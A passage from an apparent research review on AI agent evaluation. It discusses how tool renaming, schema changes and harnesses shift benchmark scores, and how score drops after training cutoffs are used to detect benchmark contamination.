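| Medical domain | 26.8 | 59.2 | 87.8 |

Lv and colleagues erased tool names by replacing them with codes such as `Tool_a2fb`. The erased-names row averages three results, each of which appears to involve only one renamed tool out of 12, so many tasks will have been unaffected. Even so, the gain from supervised training shrank from 53 points to 43, while the gain from reinforcement learning went from 62 points to 64.

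The two methods differ more in the medical domain. Supervised training added 53 points in the original domain and 32 in the medical one, while reinforcement learning added 62 and 61. The reinforcement learning result is impressive, but the change of tools was small, because each medical tool closely matched one from training.

Reversing the dependencies greatly reduced both copies' gains, to 19 points for supervised training and 23 for reinforcement learning. The lower scores alone don't prove that the models had memorised the old order, but Lv and colleagues report that both often proceeded as if it still applied, even though the tool descriptions stated the new one.

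Between steps 160 and 280 of reinforcement learning, accuracy on the unchanged test rose from 81.8% to 91.4%, but accuracy with reversed dependencies went from 44.7% to 43.6%. The last ten points of improvement therefore did not carry over when the order of the task's steps changed. The supervised model's results are harder to interpret, because it scored 13.4% after 400 training steps, below the untrained model, and 15.1% after 600, then jumped to 39.7% at the end.

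Lv and colleagues suggest a reason why reinforcement learning would hold up better when only the names or the subject change. A model trained to imitate clean recordings gets no examples of failed calls, so nothing in its training teaches it to check names against descriptions or to read error messages. A model that learns by trial and error encounters errors and loses reward when it ignores them. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that imitation has to produce brittle agents. When Lv and colleagues added recordings with reworded tools, unexpected errors and refusals to the supervised training data, the model coped much better. In their test where a familiar name acquires a new function, accuracy was 50.4% below its level on the unchanged test after standard supervised training, but only 4.1% below with the additional recordings.

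### Training on one schema or several

Renaming is a milder change than merging tools or splitting one action across several calls. Liu and colleagues tested whether training helps with these larger changes. They trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 requests from eight domains, using either the native schema alone or a mixture of seven schemas that included it. They used both supervised training and reinforcement learning, and averaged three runs of each. The table gives the untrained model's success rate under five of the schemas and how much each kind of training changed it.

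| Schema | Untrained | Supervised, native | Supervised, mixed | Reinforcement, native | Reinforcement, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 0.77 | +0.02 | −0.08 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| Fully merged | 0.36 | +0.11 | +0.34 | +0.11 | +0.43 |
| One merged tool per class | 0.66 | −0.26 | 0.00 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Transaction | 0.28 | −0.10 | +0.23 | +0.02 | +0.34 |
| Schema discovery | 0.07 | −0.05 | +0.67 | +0.06 | +0.68 |

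Reinforcement learning on the native schema raised the native score by 0.05 and the score with fully merged tools by 0.11, so the gain carried over to the merged tools and was larger there. The model was bad at using merged tools before training, however, and remained fairly bad afterwards. Training on the mixture raised the merged score by 0.43, and Liu and colleagues correctly stress that training on the native schema does not fix the model's poor performance on the hard schemas.

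Supervised training on the native schema looks more like the PIPE results. It raised the score by 0.02 on that schema but lowered it by 0.26 when the tools in each class were merged into one. ALFWorld also showed a small gain on the familiar interface and a larger loss elsewhere.

Liu and colleagues conclude that training repairs a schema only when that schema is in the training data, but some of their additional experiments don't fit this. Supervised training on the transaction schema alone raised success with fully merged tools from 0.37 to 0.75, compared with 0.69 for a training mixture that included merged tools. Reinforcement learning on transactions alone, with a mild penalty for drifting from the original model, raised schema discovery from 0.07 to 0.49 when the environment rejected invalid calls, but only to 0.08 when it silently executed them. Skills sometimes seem to transfer between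 schemas, but no one could have predicted these results from the schemas alone.

In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a model on seven changes and tested it on those and others. Its score rose by 14.6 points on the changes used in training, 8.8 points on new combinations of them, and 11.2 points on a stronger version of one. On kinds of change absent from training, its score fell by 2.4 points. In four subject domains held out of training, the model trained on mixed schemas by reinforcement learning kept 65% of its gain on transactions and 71% of its gain on schema discovery.

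Almost none of this improvement carried over to existing benchmarks. Liu and colleagues rewrote the tools of four of them, including τ²-bench, in which the agent serves customers of an airline or a shop, and BFCL, a standard test of function calls. The model trained on the mixture gained 0.03 on average under the schemas it had practised, excluding the native one, and 0.003 under schemas it had not practised. The 0.03 average comes from a single training run and includes a few substantial gains, such as 0.21 with merged tools in the τ²-bench shop.

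The native schema left the interface unchanged, but the trained model still lost between 0.01 and 0.10 on three of the benchmarks. It gained only on the two parts of τ²-bench, by 0.12 and 0.08, and there it also played the customer. So unfamiliar schemas can't be the main reason the gains disappeared. The requests, the subjects and the length of the tasks had also changed.

### How far away were the new tools?

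Two other projects report more encouraging results. CodeGym converts programming problems into practice environments by turning parts of their solutions into tools a model can call. A 32-billion-parameter model gained 8.7 points on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, after reinforcement learning in these environments. HardGen generates difficult examples of tool use, and training on them raised a model's score on BFCLv4, a later version of BFCL, from 6.88 to 20.42.

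These gains are stronger evidence of generalisation the more the test tools differ from the training tools. CodeGym's tools seem very different from τ-bench's. They are extracted from programming problems, while τ-bench's do things like cancel an order or change a flight, so the model is unlikely to have learned τ-bench's tool names or arguments from CodeGym. Both settings require the model to call a tool, read the result and use it in the next call. If training improved that skill, the gain generalises in the sense that matters. But the gain could also come from something simpler, such as making fewer formatting mistakes or giving up less often.

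τ-bench is public, so the model may have seen its tools in pretraining. Both the earlier and the later copy would share that exposure, but CodeGym's training might have made the later copy better at using it. Testing both copies again with τ-bench's tools renamed would show how much of the 8.7-point gain depends on the original names.

HardGen's result is harder to interpret. BFCL tests whether a model can choose a function and fill in its arguments, and most training data for tool use covers the same task. The functions may therefore be new to the model while the task format is familiar. The starting score of 6.88 is also low enough that a simple fix could raise it a lot. Liu and colleagues raised the untrained Qwen3-4B from 0.07 to 0.52 on schema discovery just by adding a short instruction on how to call the tools. The near-tripling of the score in HardGen could reflect a deeper skill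 or a convention that the model had been missing, and distinguishing the two would take the same kind of before-and-after test with altered tools.

A shared subject is not a reliable sign that a test is close to the training tasks, either. Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B in an artificial airline environment, then tested it on new tasks from that environment and on the airline part of τ²-bench. Supervised training beat reinforcement learning by 39.6 points on the artificial tasks but trailed it by 9.7 points on τ²-bench.

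## Does a drop with new tools show contamination?

Several agents trained on recorded solutions did worse after their actions were renamed. When outsiders can't inspect a commercial model's training data, a similar drop in its score isn't enough to show that the benchmark leaked. Scores can fall a long way on tasks that no model has seen before, and a model that has memorised a benchmark's answers can keep its score when the tools change.

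### Large drops on new tasks

Liu and colleagues wrote their own test, so the models could not have memorised it from a public benchmark. They specified 12 domains by hand, had a program sample the correct calls, and used a language model to turn each set of calls into a natural request with a few distracting remarks. This produced 2,748 requests, each needing one to six calls. They ran nine open models on all of them under 32 equivalent schemas, and two closed models, gpt-6-luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, under 13.

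Success rates ranged from 0% to 97%, depending on the schema. Both closed models' rates changed by 32 points. Splitting the tools did little harm, even when it produced about ten times as many, but merging all of a domain's tools into one lowered the open models' success rates by a median of 19 points.

Results varied widely around that median. The table shows how many points each of four models lost under full merging, depending on where the merged tool puts its arguments.

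| Model | Native score (%) | One field per argument | One shared object | One object per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76 | −1 | −33 | −22 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 77 | −70 | −73 | −74 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 79 | −79 | −55 | −3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84 | −1 | −64 | −2 |

Gemma-4-12B fails completely with one arrangement of the arguments but gets nearly its full score when the same arguments are moved into separate objects. Qwen3.5-27B handles two of the arrangements but fails most tasks under the third. Leaked tasks can't explain these differences, because the tasks were new and were the same under every arrangement. Familiarity with certain styles of tool might explain some of the differences, since a model can have seen many thermostat controls without having seen these requests.

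Liu and colleagues also sorted the failures automatically into seven modes. Four involve a visible error: the agent loops until it runs out of turns, breaks the steps of a transaction, makes a rejected call and never recovers, or picks a tool from the wrong group. The other three show no visible error: the agent takes too few actions, takes too many, or takes the right ones with wrong values. Fully merged tools mostly led to rejected calls, transactions to broken steps, and schema discovery to wrong values. The labels are approximate; in a blind audit, they matched the majority label from three language models in 77% of the cases that allowed a comparison.

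With fully merged tools, the environment rejected 66% of Qwen3-4B's calls, typically because the model called a native name such as `set_thermostat` instead of the merged tool. When Liu and colleagues executed such calls rather than rejecting them, Qwen3-4B's success rate rose by 38 points and Qwen3-30B-A3B's by 69. The rejected calls look a lot like the "legacy" calls in PIPE, where trained agents kept using names that no longer existed.

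These models had not practised with the native tools. The current schema still listed the old names as permitted values of the `operation` argument, and the models used those values as tool names. A call to a tool that doesn't exist can therefore come from misreading the schema. PIPE's legacy calls are better evidence of memorisation, because PIPE replaces the old names entirely and because the untrained copies rarely made such calls in the environments where the trained copies made many.

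### The same test on public benchmarks

Liu and colleagues then rewrote the tools of τ²-bench and BFCL. They did the same for AutomationBench, which covers workflows across business applications, and MCP-Atlas, which uses tools from Model Context Protocol servers. These are the scores of Qwen3.5-27B, the stronger of the two models they tested.

| Benchmark | Original tools | Fully merged tools |
|---|---|---|
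| τ²-bench, airline | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| τ²-bench, shop | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| BFCL | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| AutomationBench | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| MCP-Atlas | 0.54 | 0.28 |

Changes to how individual tools are presented lowered scores much less. Nesting the arguments, reordering them or adding a prefix to the names never lowered this model's score by more than 0.09. Deleting the descriptions did more harm on BFCL, where the score fell by 0.23.

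The BFCL result could reflect a leak, but it doesn't prove one. The benchmark is public, and the model's score fell almost to zero, whereas the same model lost only 1 point on the purpose-written tasks when their tools were merged with one field per argument. But the tests also differ in that only the purpose-written one let the model retry after an invalid call, and the BFCL tasks run over several turns. Any of these differences could have caused the larger drop. Letting the model retry on BFCL would test whether the lack of retries contributed, and writing new requests for BFCL's existing tools would test whether the old requests had leaked.

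### Two harnesses for the same games

A harness can change a score a lot even when the available actions stay the same. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Semi-Private set of games with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. It published both results on the same day in September 2026.

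The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. The two headline scores come from different reasoning-effort settings, but the gap remains when the settings match. At maximum effort, the scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. At low effort, they were 17.5% and 98.0%.

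OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described how losing memory affects play. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and switching on compaction raised the score to 38.3%.

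Astra's two scores come from the same model with the same training data, so the gap between them measures the effect of the harness. The gap doesn't show whether the training data included similar games, because any such exposure would have been the same in both runs.

The gap also reflects more than reliance on a familiar interface. The Standard harness is less familiar to Astra because OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, but the harness also withholds information that would help any player. Liu and colleagues use equivalent schemas, which keep the available actions the same, to avoid withholding useful information.

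Mixing harnesses can also create an apparent benchmark gain. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both models, Astra scores 62.7%, and the gain is 55 points instead of 92. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic above 97%, but those scores are comparable with Astra's 62.7% only if they came from the same harness. NVIDIA claims that its AVO agent system raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100%, which is a fair measure of the system's effect only if both figures come from the same games.

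### Leaked answers work under any name

The opposite error occurs when a model was trained on the answers and the new tools fail to reveal it. Suppose the invented shop's test tasks leaked together with their solutions, and a model has memorized that the customer with the wrong jacket should receive item 884. Renaming `select_item` to `tool_b7` doesn't make that number less useful. The model still has to read the descriptions to find the selection tool, but it could then select item 884 without searching for it.

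Any schema that passes Liu and colleagues' validator preserves this advantage, because it doesn't change the native actions or the final state, which are what a leaked solution contains.

The same problem arises with real programming tasks. If a harness renamed the file-editing tool, a model that had memorised a fix from SWE-bench Verified could still apply it.

A simple calculation shows how badly the check can miss this. Let *p* be the share of tasks that a model can solve by ability and *q* the share whose solutions it remembers, and assume the two are independent. Let *t* be the chance that the model manages to express a solution with the new tools. Then

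score with old tools = p + (1 − p)q

score with new tools = t[p + (1 − p)q]

With p = 0.5, q = 0.4 and t = 0.95, the model scores 70% with the old tools and 66.5% with the new ones. A clean copy with the same ability (q = 0) falls from 50% to 47.5%. The leak inflates the original score by 20 points, but the exposed model falls only 1 point further than the clean one, which in practice would be too small a difference to distinguish from noise.

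The calculation assumes that remembered solutions are as easy to translate as solutions the model works out. If the model remembers only the literal text of the calls, *t* will be lower for remembered solutions, and renaming will expose more of the inflation. Researchers could measure this by training one copy of a model on a benchmark's answers, keeping another clean, and renaming the tools for both. Nobody appears to have published that experiment, so for now the argument that leaks survive a change of tools rests on reasoning alone.

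More flexible grading doesn't solve the problem either. *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, accepts any patch that passes its tests. Memorising one official solution is therefore less useful, but tasks and successful patches can still enter later training data, and a model that reproduces one of those patches will pass.

To remove the advantage, a researcher has to change the task's content. In the shop, this could mean new stock and new item numbers, so that 884 is now a pair of boots. *WeightBench* (2026), which asks agents to analyse and edit the internal weights of neural networks, applies this idea by regenerating the networks from fresh random seeds and rearranging their hidden dimensions. The networks should behave as before, but an agent that has memorised where a flaw was will look in the wrong place.

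*DreamBench-SWE* (2026) tests whether coding agents remember information from earlier sessions. For some of its tasks, the answer is a random string that the benchmark generates only after its public materials are final. An agent can't have memorised the string from those materials and has practically no chance of guessing it. This protection covers only tasks that depend on such strings, and it fails if someone accidentally leaves the hidden answers where the agent can read them. An agent can also still benefit from having practised tasks of the same general form.

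### A change that control models barely notice

Renaming tools has little effect on most general models. When Liu and colleagues used meaningless codes as tool names, the scores of eight of the nine open models changed by at most 3 points. But in PIPE, the AgentLM models lost nearly all their points in one simulated shop when two action names changed. These results are compatible because the AgentLM models had trained on recordings full of the two original names, while the general models had no comparable training on Liu and colleagues' tools.

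Even training on recordings from the same benchmark doesn't always have this effect. Agent-FLAN also learned from AgentBench recordings, but its training was meant to separate reasoning from following a format. In an environment that tests the use of an operating system, it scored 6.25 with the original names, 9.72 with synonyms and 6.94 with codes. In the shop, however, its score fell from 46.1 with the original names to 13.6 with synonyms and 0 with codes. Gu and colleagues didn't test the parts of the training design separately, so they don't credit it for the better results.

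This contrast suggests that the best diagnostic change barely affects the control models' scores. If models without the suspected exposure score about the same before and after, greater difficulty is a poor explanation for a large drop in the suspect model. Meaningless names with intact descriptions nearly meet this standard for most models. Full merging doesn't, and subtracting the average loss doesn't fix the problem. Comparable control models lost anywhere from 1 to 79 points, which is too wide a range to estimate how much an unexposed copy of the suspect model would have lost.

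Testing whether a change is mild requires real tasks. Liu and colleagues tried to predict a schema's difficulty from simple one-step instructions and got misleading results. Six of seven older models followed the schema-discovery procedure on 67% to 100% of these instructions but solved only 3% to 29% of the tasks that required it. Running about 100 real tasks per schema ranked the schemas by difficulty fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.81 with the ranking from the full set. Confirming that a control's score has barely changed takes more than 100 tasks, because a score near 50% on that many has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

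### When the control is a weaker model

The rule's weak point is that control models differ from the suspected model in ability as well as exposure, and ability affects how much a model depends on names. Replacing names with codes cut Qwen2.5-7B's success rate from 54% to 27%, but the 14-billion-parameter version lost only 3 points and the 32-billion version lost none. Someone who used the largest model as a control for the smallest could mistake the smaller model's weakness for contamination.

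A very weak control causes a different problem, because a score near zero can't fall much. Before training, Qwen3-14B scored 9.6 in AgentGym's WebShop and stayed there when the names changed. This doesn't show that the new names would be harmless for a model that scores 89, as the trained copy did.

When the control's score is low, which model appears to drop more can depend on whether the drop is measured in points or as a percentage of the original score. In the same shop, the trained Gemma3-4B lost more points than the untrained copy but a smaller percentage of its score (27% versus 51%). Neither measure is clearly right. If a new name makes each successful attempt fail with some fixed probability, the percentage is the better measure, and by that measure this result is no evidence that training increased the reliance on names.

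Choosing a control with the same score as the suspect on the original test biases the comparison if the suspect is contaminated. In the earlier calculation, the exposed model scores 70% with an ability of 50%. A clean model that also scores 70% is more capable, and may handle new names better for that reason alone. The comparison would then overstate how much the suspect relies on the interface.

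The control may also have had some exposure to the original action names. GPT-5-mini, one of the untrained agents that Gu and colleagues tested, scored 21.9 in AgentGym's WebShop with those names, but only 6.7 when they were replaced with synonyms and 7.3 when they were replaced with codes. Its training data may have included the original names, or the new instructions may have been harder for it to follow.

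The best control is a copy of the same model from before the training in question, which Gu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues used in their training experiments. Developers have such copies, but outsiders usually don't. Outsiders can instead use several models of similar size and age as controls, and more than one set of new names. A drop that appears with only one set is doubtful evidence of contamination. For example, GPT-4o-mini scored 21.5 in the operating-system environment with the original names, 22.2 with synonyms, and 6.9 with codes.

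### What a result allows one to conclude

If the suspect's score falls while a good control holds steady, the suspect relies on the familiar interface, as the trained Qwen3-8B did in ALFWorld. This doesn't show that the model saw the test tasks, because training on other tasks with the same interface can have the same effect. Supervised training on native tools alone lowered Qwen3-4B's score with one merged tool per class by 26 points, even though Liu and colleagues had rejected every training request whose domain and correct calls matched those of a test request.

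If both models' scores fall by similar amounts, the new interface is probably just harder to use. In TextCraft, a text game about crafting objects, Gemma3-4B lost an average of 8.5 points with the new names both before and after training, so the 12-point gain from training did not shrink.

If neither model's score falls much, the suspect model doesn't depend heavily on the old names, but it may still have memorized the answers. The trained Qwen3-8B kept most of its gain in WebShop. It may have learned to shop, or it may have memorized purchases from the recordings that also suited the test tasks. New names can't distinguish between these explanations, because the products and the correct purchases stayed the same.

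## What happens to scores on tasks written after the cutoff?

Memorised answers are as useful as before when tools have new names, but they don't help on tasks written after a model's training cutoff. In 2023 and 2024, researchers found several large drops in score at the cutoff, mostly on programming problems. More recent results are mixed, and many models do about as well on new tasks as on old ones.

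### Measuring a drop at the cutoff

The researcher starts by dating each task from when its content first became public, which may be well before its official publication. *BioStudyBench* (2026), which tests agents on biomedical studies, dates each paper by its earliest appearance on a preprint server, on a journal's website or in print. This rule excluded 95 candidate papers that had appeared earlier as preprints.

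Next, the researcher needs each model's cutoff. If the developer hasn't published one, *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's release date. A model can't have trained on problems that appeared after its release unless the developer later updated it, so this is a cautious choice for the newer group of tasks. But it also puts some tasks the model never saw in the older group, which makes any drop look smaller.

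With the tasks split into two groups, the simplest measure of post-cutoff decay is

decay = accuracy before the cutoff − accuracy after the cutoff

The harness has to be the same for both groups. *SWE-rebench* (2025), which continually collects new programming tasks from public repositories, runs every model with one simple harness and identical instructions. It also runs each model five times on the full benchmark, because an agent's success varies between attempts.

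*BioStudyBench* rejects the quicker method of using old tasks and telling the model to ignore anything it learned after a certain date, because earlier studies found that models still use later knowledge when it is relevant.

Subtracting the score on newer tasks from the score on older ones is misleading if the newer tasks are harder. Suppose a model solves 80% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, whatever their date. If 80 of 100 older tasks are easy, it solves 70 of the 100. If only 40 of 100 newer tasks are easy, it solves 50. The score drops by 20 points even though no tasks leaked into the training data.

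A regression can hold difficulty fixed:

log[p / (1 − p)] = a + b·D + c·P

In this equation, p is the probability that the model solves a task, D is the task's difficulty, and P is 0 for tasks written before the cutoff and 1 for tasks written after it. The ratio p/(1 − p) is the odds of success, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. For tasks of equal difficulty, the odds after the cutoff are eᶜ times the odds before it. If eᶜ is 0.5 and the model has an 80% chance of solving a task from before the cutoff, its odds on an equally difficult task from after the cutoff are 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%. In the invented example, c is zero, so the odds are the same before and after the cutoff.

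Difficulty must be measured independently of the model under test, because leaked tasks would look easy to it. Contest websites are convenient because they publish ratings of how hard each problem is for people.

### Old problems solved, new ones failed

The first evidence was an informal report in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. The engineer Horace He reported that, on some of the easiest problems from the programming contest website Codeforces, GPT-4 had solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones (cited in Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023, *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*). Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, but twenty problems were too few to tell whether the recent ones were harder in some way that the site's ratings missed.

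Roberts and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much larger scale. They collected Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 and tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo on them. Both models had a cutoff of September 2021. The main analysis covers 6,738 problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it. They call this a natural experiment because the cutoff divides the problems into two groups without the researchers' intervention.

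They also counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code. A widely copied problem is more likely to be in the training data, and to be there repeatedly. If memorisation helps, a model should do better on widely copied problems, but only on those from before the cutoff. People might also prefer to copy easy or well-written problems, but this should produce the same pattern before and after the cutoff.

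The regression therefore lets the effects of difficulty and copying change at the cutoff:

log[p / (1 − p)] = a + b·D + g·H + P·(c + d·D + h·H)

H is the logarithm of the number of mentions on GitHub, and p is now the probability of passing one of a problem's test cases. The effect of copying is g before the cutoff and g + h after it. The table gives these effects as odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals. A ratio of 1 means copying has no effect.

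| Model | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.045 (1.039 to 1.051) | 1.000 (0.986 to 1.014) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1.025 (1.019 to 1.031) | 1.014 (0.998 to 1.030) |

For GPT-4, the association disappears at the cutoff, which is what memorisation would produce. *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?* (2024), a later presentation of the same work, adds that a firm conclusion needs a statistically significant difference between the two ratios. GPT-4 meets this condition on Codeforces. The evidence of memorisation is weaker for GPT-3.5-Turbo because its two intervals overlap.

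The association is also modest. An increase of five units in H, or about 150 times as many mentions if the logarithm is natural, raises GPT-4's odds of passing a test case by about 25%. This is good evidence that exposure helped, but it doesn't show how much scores were inflated, because even a problem rarely mentioned on GitHub may have been in the training data.

GPT-4's odds of success also fell less steeply with difficulty after the cutoff. Each added unit of difficulty multiplied the odds by 0.084 before the cutoff and by 0.204 after it. Roberts and colleagues found that differences in the number of test cases could not explain this change, but they leave open the possibility that some unmeasured change affected both the problems and the scores.

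The results are starker on Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles. The researchers asked both models for the final answer alone, and each model solved some of the 765 older puzzles but none of the 72 newer ones. The researchers take the correct answers as a sign of memorisation, which is reasonable because people normally write a program to solve these puzzles.

### From single problems to whole datasets

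Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, applied the same idea to the release dates of whole datasets. They tested 12 models on 16 datasets of classification tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion. In 136 of the 192 pairs of model and dataset, the dataset was released before the model's data collection ended. In the other 56, it was released afterward.

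For each pair of model and dataset, Li and Flanigan checked whether the model beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Models did so significantly more often on the older datasets. To check that the newer datasets weren't simply harder, they looked at the accuracy of earlier language models trained specifically for each task. That accuracy did not correlate with the datasets' release dates (R² = 0.001).

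OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, scored higher than the older text-davinci-001 on datasets from before 2021 but lower on datasets from 2021 onwards. The newer version's training data ran to June 2021, and the older one's to October 2019. Testing only on the older datasets would have shown an improvement that did not carry over to the newer ones.

Li and Flanigan use "task contamination" to mean that the training data included examples of the task, even if none of the test questions leaked. Their results could therefore reflect exposure to a dataset's format and labels as well as memorised answers. They describe comparing scores by date as "high recall, but low precision", meaning that it will probably catch contamination that raises scores, but other changes over time can produce the same pattern.

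### LiveCodeBench

Both of these studies worked with past data. Jain and colleagues instead built a benchmark, LiveCodeBench, that could keep adding problems as new models came out. Its first published version had 511 problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024: 267 from AtCoder, 235 from LeetCode and 9 from Codeforces. A model writes ten programs for each problem, and its score is the share of programs that pass every test.

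Several models' scores dropped clearly on newer LeetCode problems. The coding models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in September 2023 scored much lower on problems from about that time onwards. The 33-billion-parameter base model, which had only been pretrained, scored about 60% on problems from May 2023 and about 0% on those from September. GPT-4o's scores dropped on problems published from November 2023 onwards, around its stated cutoff. Codestral, a coding model from the French company Mistral, scored 36.5% on problems from May 2023 to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

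Scores on AtCoder stayed fairly level over the same months, for DeepSeek's models as well as the others, which makes it less likely that the problems had just become harder. One would expect this pattern if the models' training data included LeetCode problems and solutions but few from AtCoder.

The other is GPT-4-Turbo, whose cutoff was April 2023. Every problem in the benchmark was new to it, so it can serve as a control. Its scores did not change drastically from month to month, which suggests that LeetCode's contests did not suddenly become harder in September. The stable AtCoder scores and GPT-4-Turbo's stable scores make DeepSeek's drop some of the best evidence of contamination that this method has produced.

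The Claude 3 results are harder to interpret. The models' stated cutoff was August 2023, so a few months of problems fell before it, but their scores showed no comparable drop. Anthropic's training data may not have included those problems, or the models may have trained on them and gained little.

Jain and colleagues also compared scores on the easiest LiveCodeBench problems with scores on HumanEval+, an older programming test. DeepSeek's smallest instruction-trained model scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ and 26.3% on the LiveCodeBench problems. Many other open models with additional training also did much better on HumanEval+, while most commercial models did about equally well on both. This comparison is weaker evidence of contamination than the one within LeetCode, because the two tests contain different kinds of problem and HumanEval+ is easier.

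### Where new tasks come from

Contests suit this method well because each problem has an exact date, a difficulty rating and an automatic test. But they cover only a narrow range of work, so researchers have looked for new tasks elsewhere. The way to date a task differs by source, and any source can contain material that was already in the model's training data.

| Source | What sets the date | What the model may already know |
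|---|---|---|
| Programming contests | The day of the contest | An older problem with the same solution |
| Code repositories | The date of the issue or its fix | The rest of the project's code |
| Changed facts | The date of the change | The fact that used to be true |
| Software vulnerabilities | The date of public disclosure | The same weakness in other software |
| Circuit designs | The date of the recorded version | An earlier version of the circuit |

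Code repositories provide realistic tasks, but one project's tasks can be much harder than another's. *SWE-bench-secret* (Kio, 2024) shows how this can spoil a comparison by date. Kio gave two GPT-4o agents 58 private tasks, half from 2024 and half from the two years before. One agent solved one task and the other solved two, all from 2024, which is the opposite of what contamination would produce. But 27 of the 29 tasks from 2024 came from one project, and Kio had deliberately chosen the earlier tasks from two others. Because date and project overlapped almost completely, their effects are hard to separate, and three successes would be too few to do so anyway.

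An exam question or programming problem written after the cutoff may still depend on knowledge that was available long before, as Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *AntiLeakBench*. They build questions from facts that changed after the cutoff, using Wikidata, a public database of facts with start and end dates. For instance, the footballer Lionel Messi left Paris Saint-Germain in June 2023 and joined Inter Miami in July. A program finds the change, retrieves a version of a Wikipedia article from after it, and generates a question about which team Messi plays for. The model receives the article along with the question.

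Wu and colleagues tested 12 models and found that accuracy generally fell after the cutoff. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, for example, was stable until its October 2023 cutoff and then declined. In the multiple-choice version, one wrong option is an answer that used to be correct. Over the period tested, Mistral-Nemo's share of correct answers fell from 91.0% to 85.5%, and its share of outdated answers rose from 6.4% to 13.3%.

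They conclude that contamination inflates scores on questions from before the cutoff, but there is a more specific explanation. The article given to the model always contains the correct answer. For questions from before the cutoff, the article agrees with what the model learned in training, but for later questions it contradicts it. The extra outdated answers suggest that the model sometimes answers from its training data instead of the article. This is a weakness, but it can occur even if no test questions leaked.

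Some models' scores also began to decline before their cutoff. Wu and colleagues suggest that the training data contains less about the last few months before it, because websites take time to cover new events. A cutoff is therefore a less sharp boundary than the formulas imply, and some tasks dated just before it may be nearly as unfamiliar to a model as those dated after it.

Computer security has a steady supply of new tasks because researchers keep discovering vulnerabilities. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng et al., 2025) tests whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in 12 simulated systems. The systems draw on public reports of real incidents from the past decade and include one vulnerability that nobody had disclosed. A model can't have read about that one, but most of the other weaknesses are in public databases. The best fully automated method succeeded in 31% of complete attacks.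 That low rate doesn't show a decline after the cutoff, because a model can know about a type of vulnerability and still fail to exploit it.

### Recent results without a consistent drop

*SGAnalog* (Li and Ding, 2026) provides one of the most up-to-date comparisons, using new circuit designs from Tiny Tapeout, a project in which many people share the cost of manufacturing a chip. Each design is linked to an exact, dated version of its files. In the main task, a model is given a circuit diagram and must list every component and connection. An answer counts as correct only if it describes exactly the same circuit. The table shows the results on 66 tasks for six of the seven models. The seventh, Claude Haiku 4.5, solved only one.

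| Model | Stated cutoff | Tasks after cutoff | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | 38 | 10.7 | 15.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | January 2025 | 36 | 40.0 | 38.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 13 | 62.3 | 30.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | January 2026 | 13 | 22.6 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | 13 | 45.3 | 30.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | 0 | 51.5 | n/a |

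The two models with the oldest cutoffs have the most even split between tasks written before and after the cutoff, and neither scores clearly lower on the newer ones. The three models with cutoffs in early 2026 all do worse on newer tasks, and Fable 5's score is halved. But these three share the same 13 newer tasks, so their drops are closer to one observation than three. Fable 5 and Sol each solved four of the 13.

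The 13 tasks may be harder. Opus 5's scores could help settle this, because all 66 tasks are from before its cutoff. If it also scores much lower on those 13 than on the other 53, difficulty is the likelier explanation. Li and Ding say their comparison is not an estimate of contamination. They note that difficulty differs between the two groups, that similar circuits can appear in both, and that an earlier version of a "new" design may already have been public.

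Other work from 2026 also finds no consistent drop. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can rediscover the findings of published research, and compares scores on tasks of equal difficulty from before and after the cutoff. Across two models and three levels of difficulty, scores were lower after the cutoff in three comparisons and higher in the other three. The largest fall was from 64.6 to 42.1, for o4-mini on easy tasks, but the later score has a margin of 21.4, so this fall is weak evidence by itself.

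*ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, finds that 14 of 15 models did at least as well on questions whose source appeared after their cutoff as on older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 59.6% on the older questions and 76.5% on the newer ones. Contamination can't explain higher scores on the newer questions, so those were probably easier for these models. If so, the difference in difficulty could hide a modest effect of contamination on the older ones. Some models also had very few newer questions (GPT-5.4 had only three).

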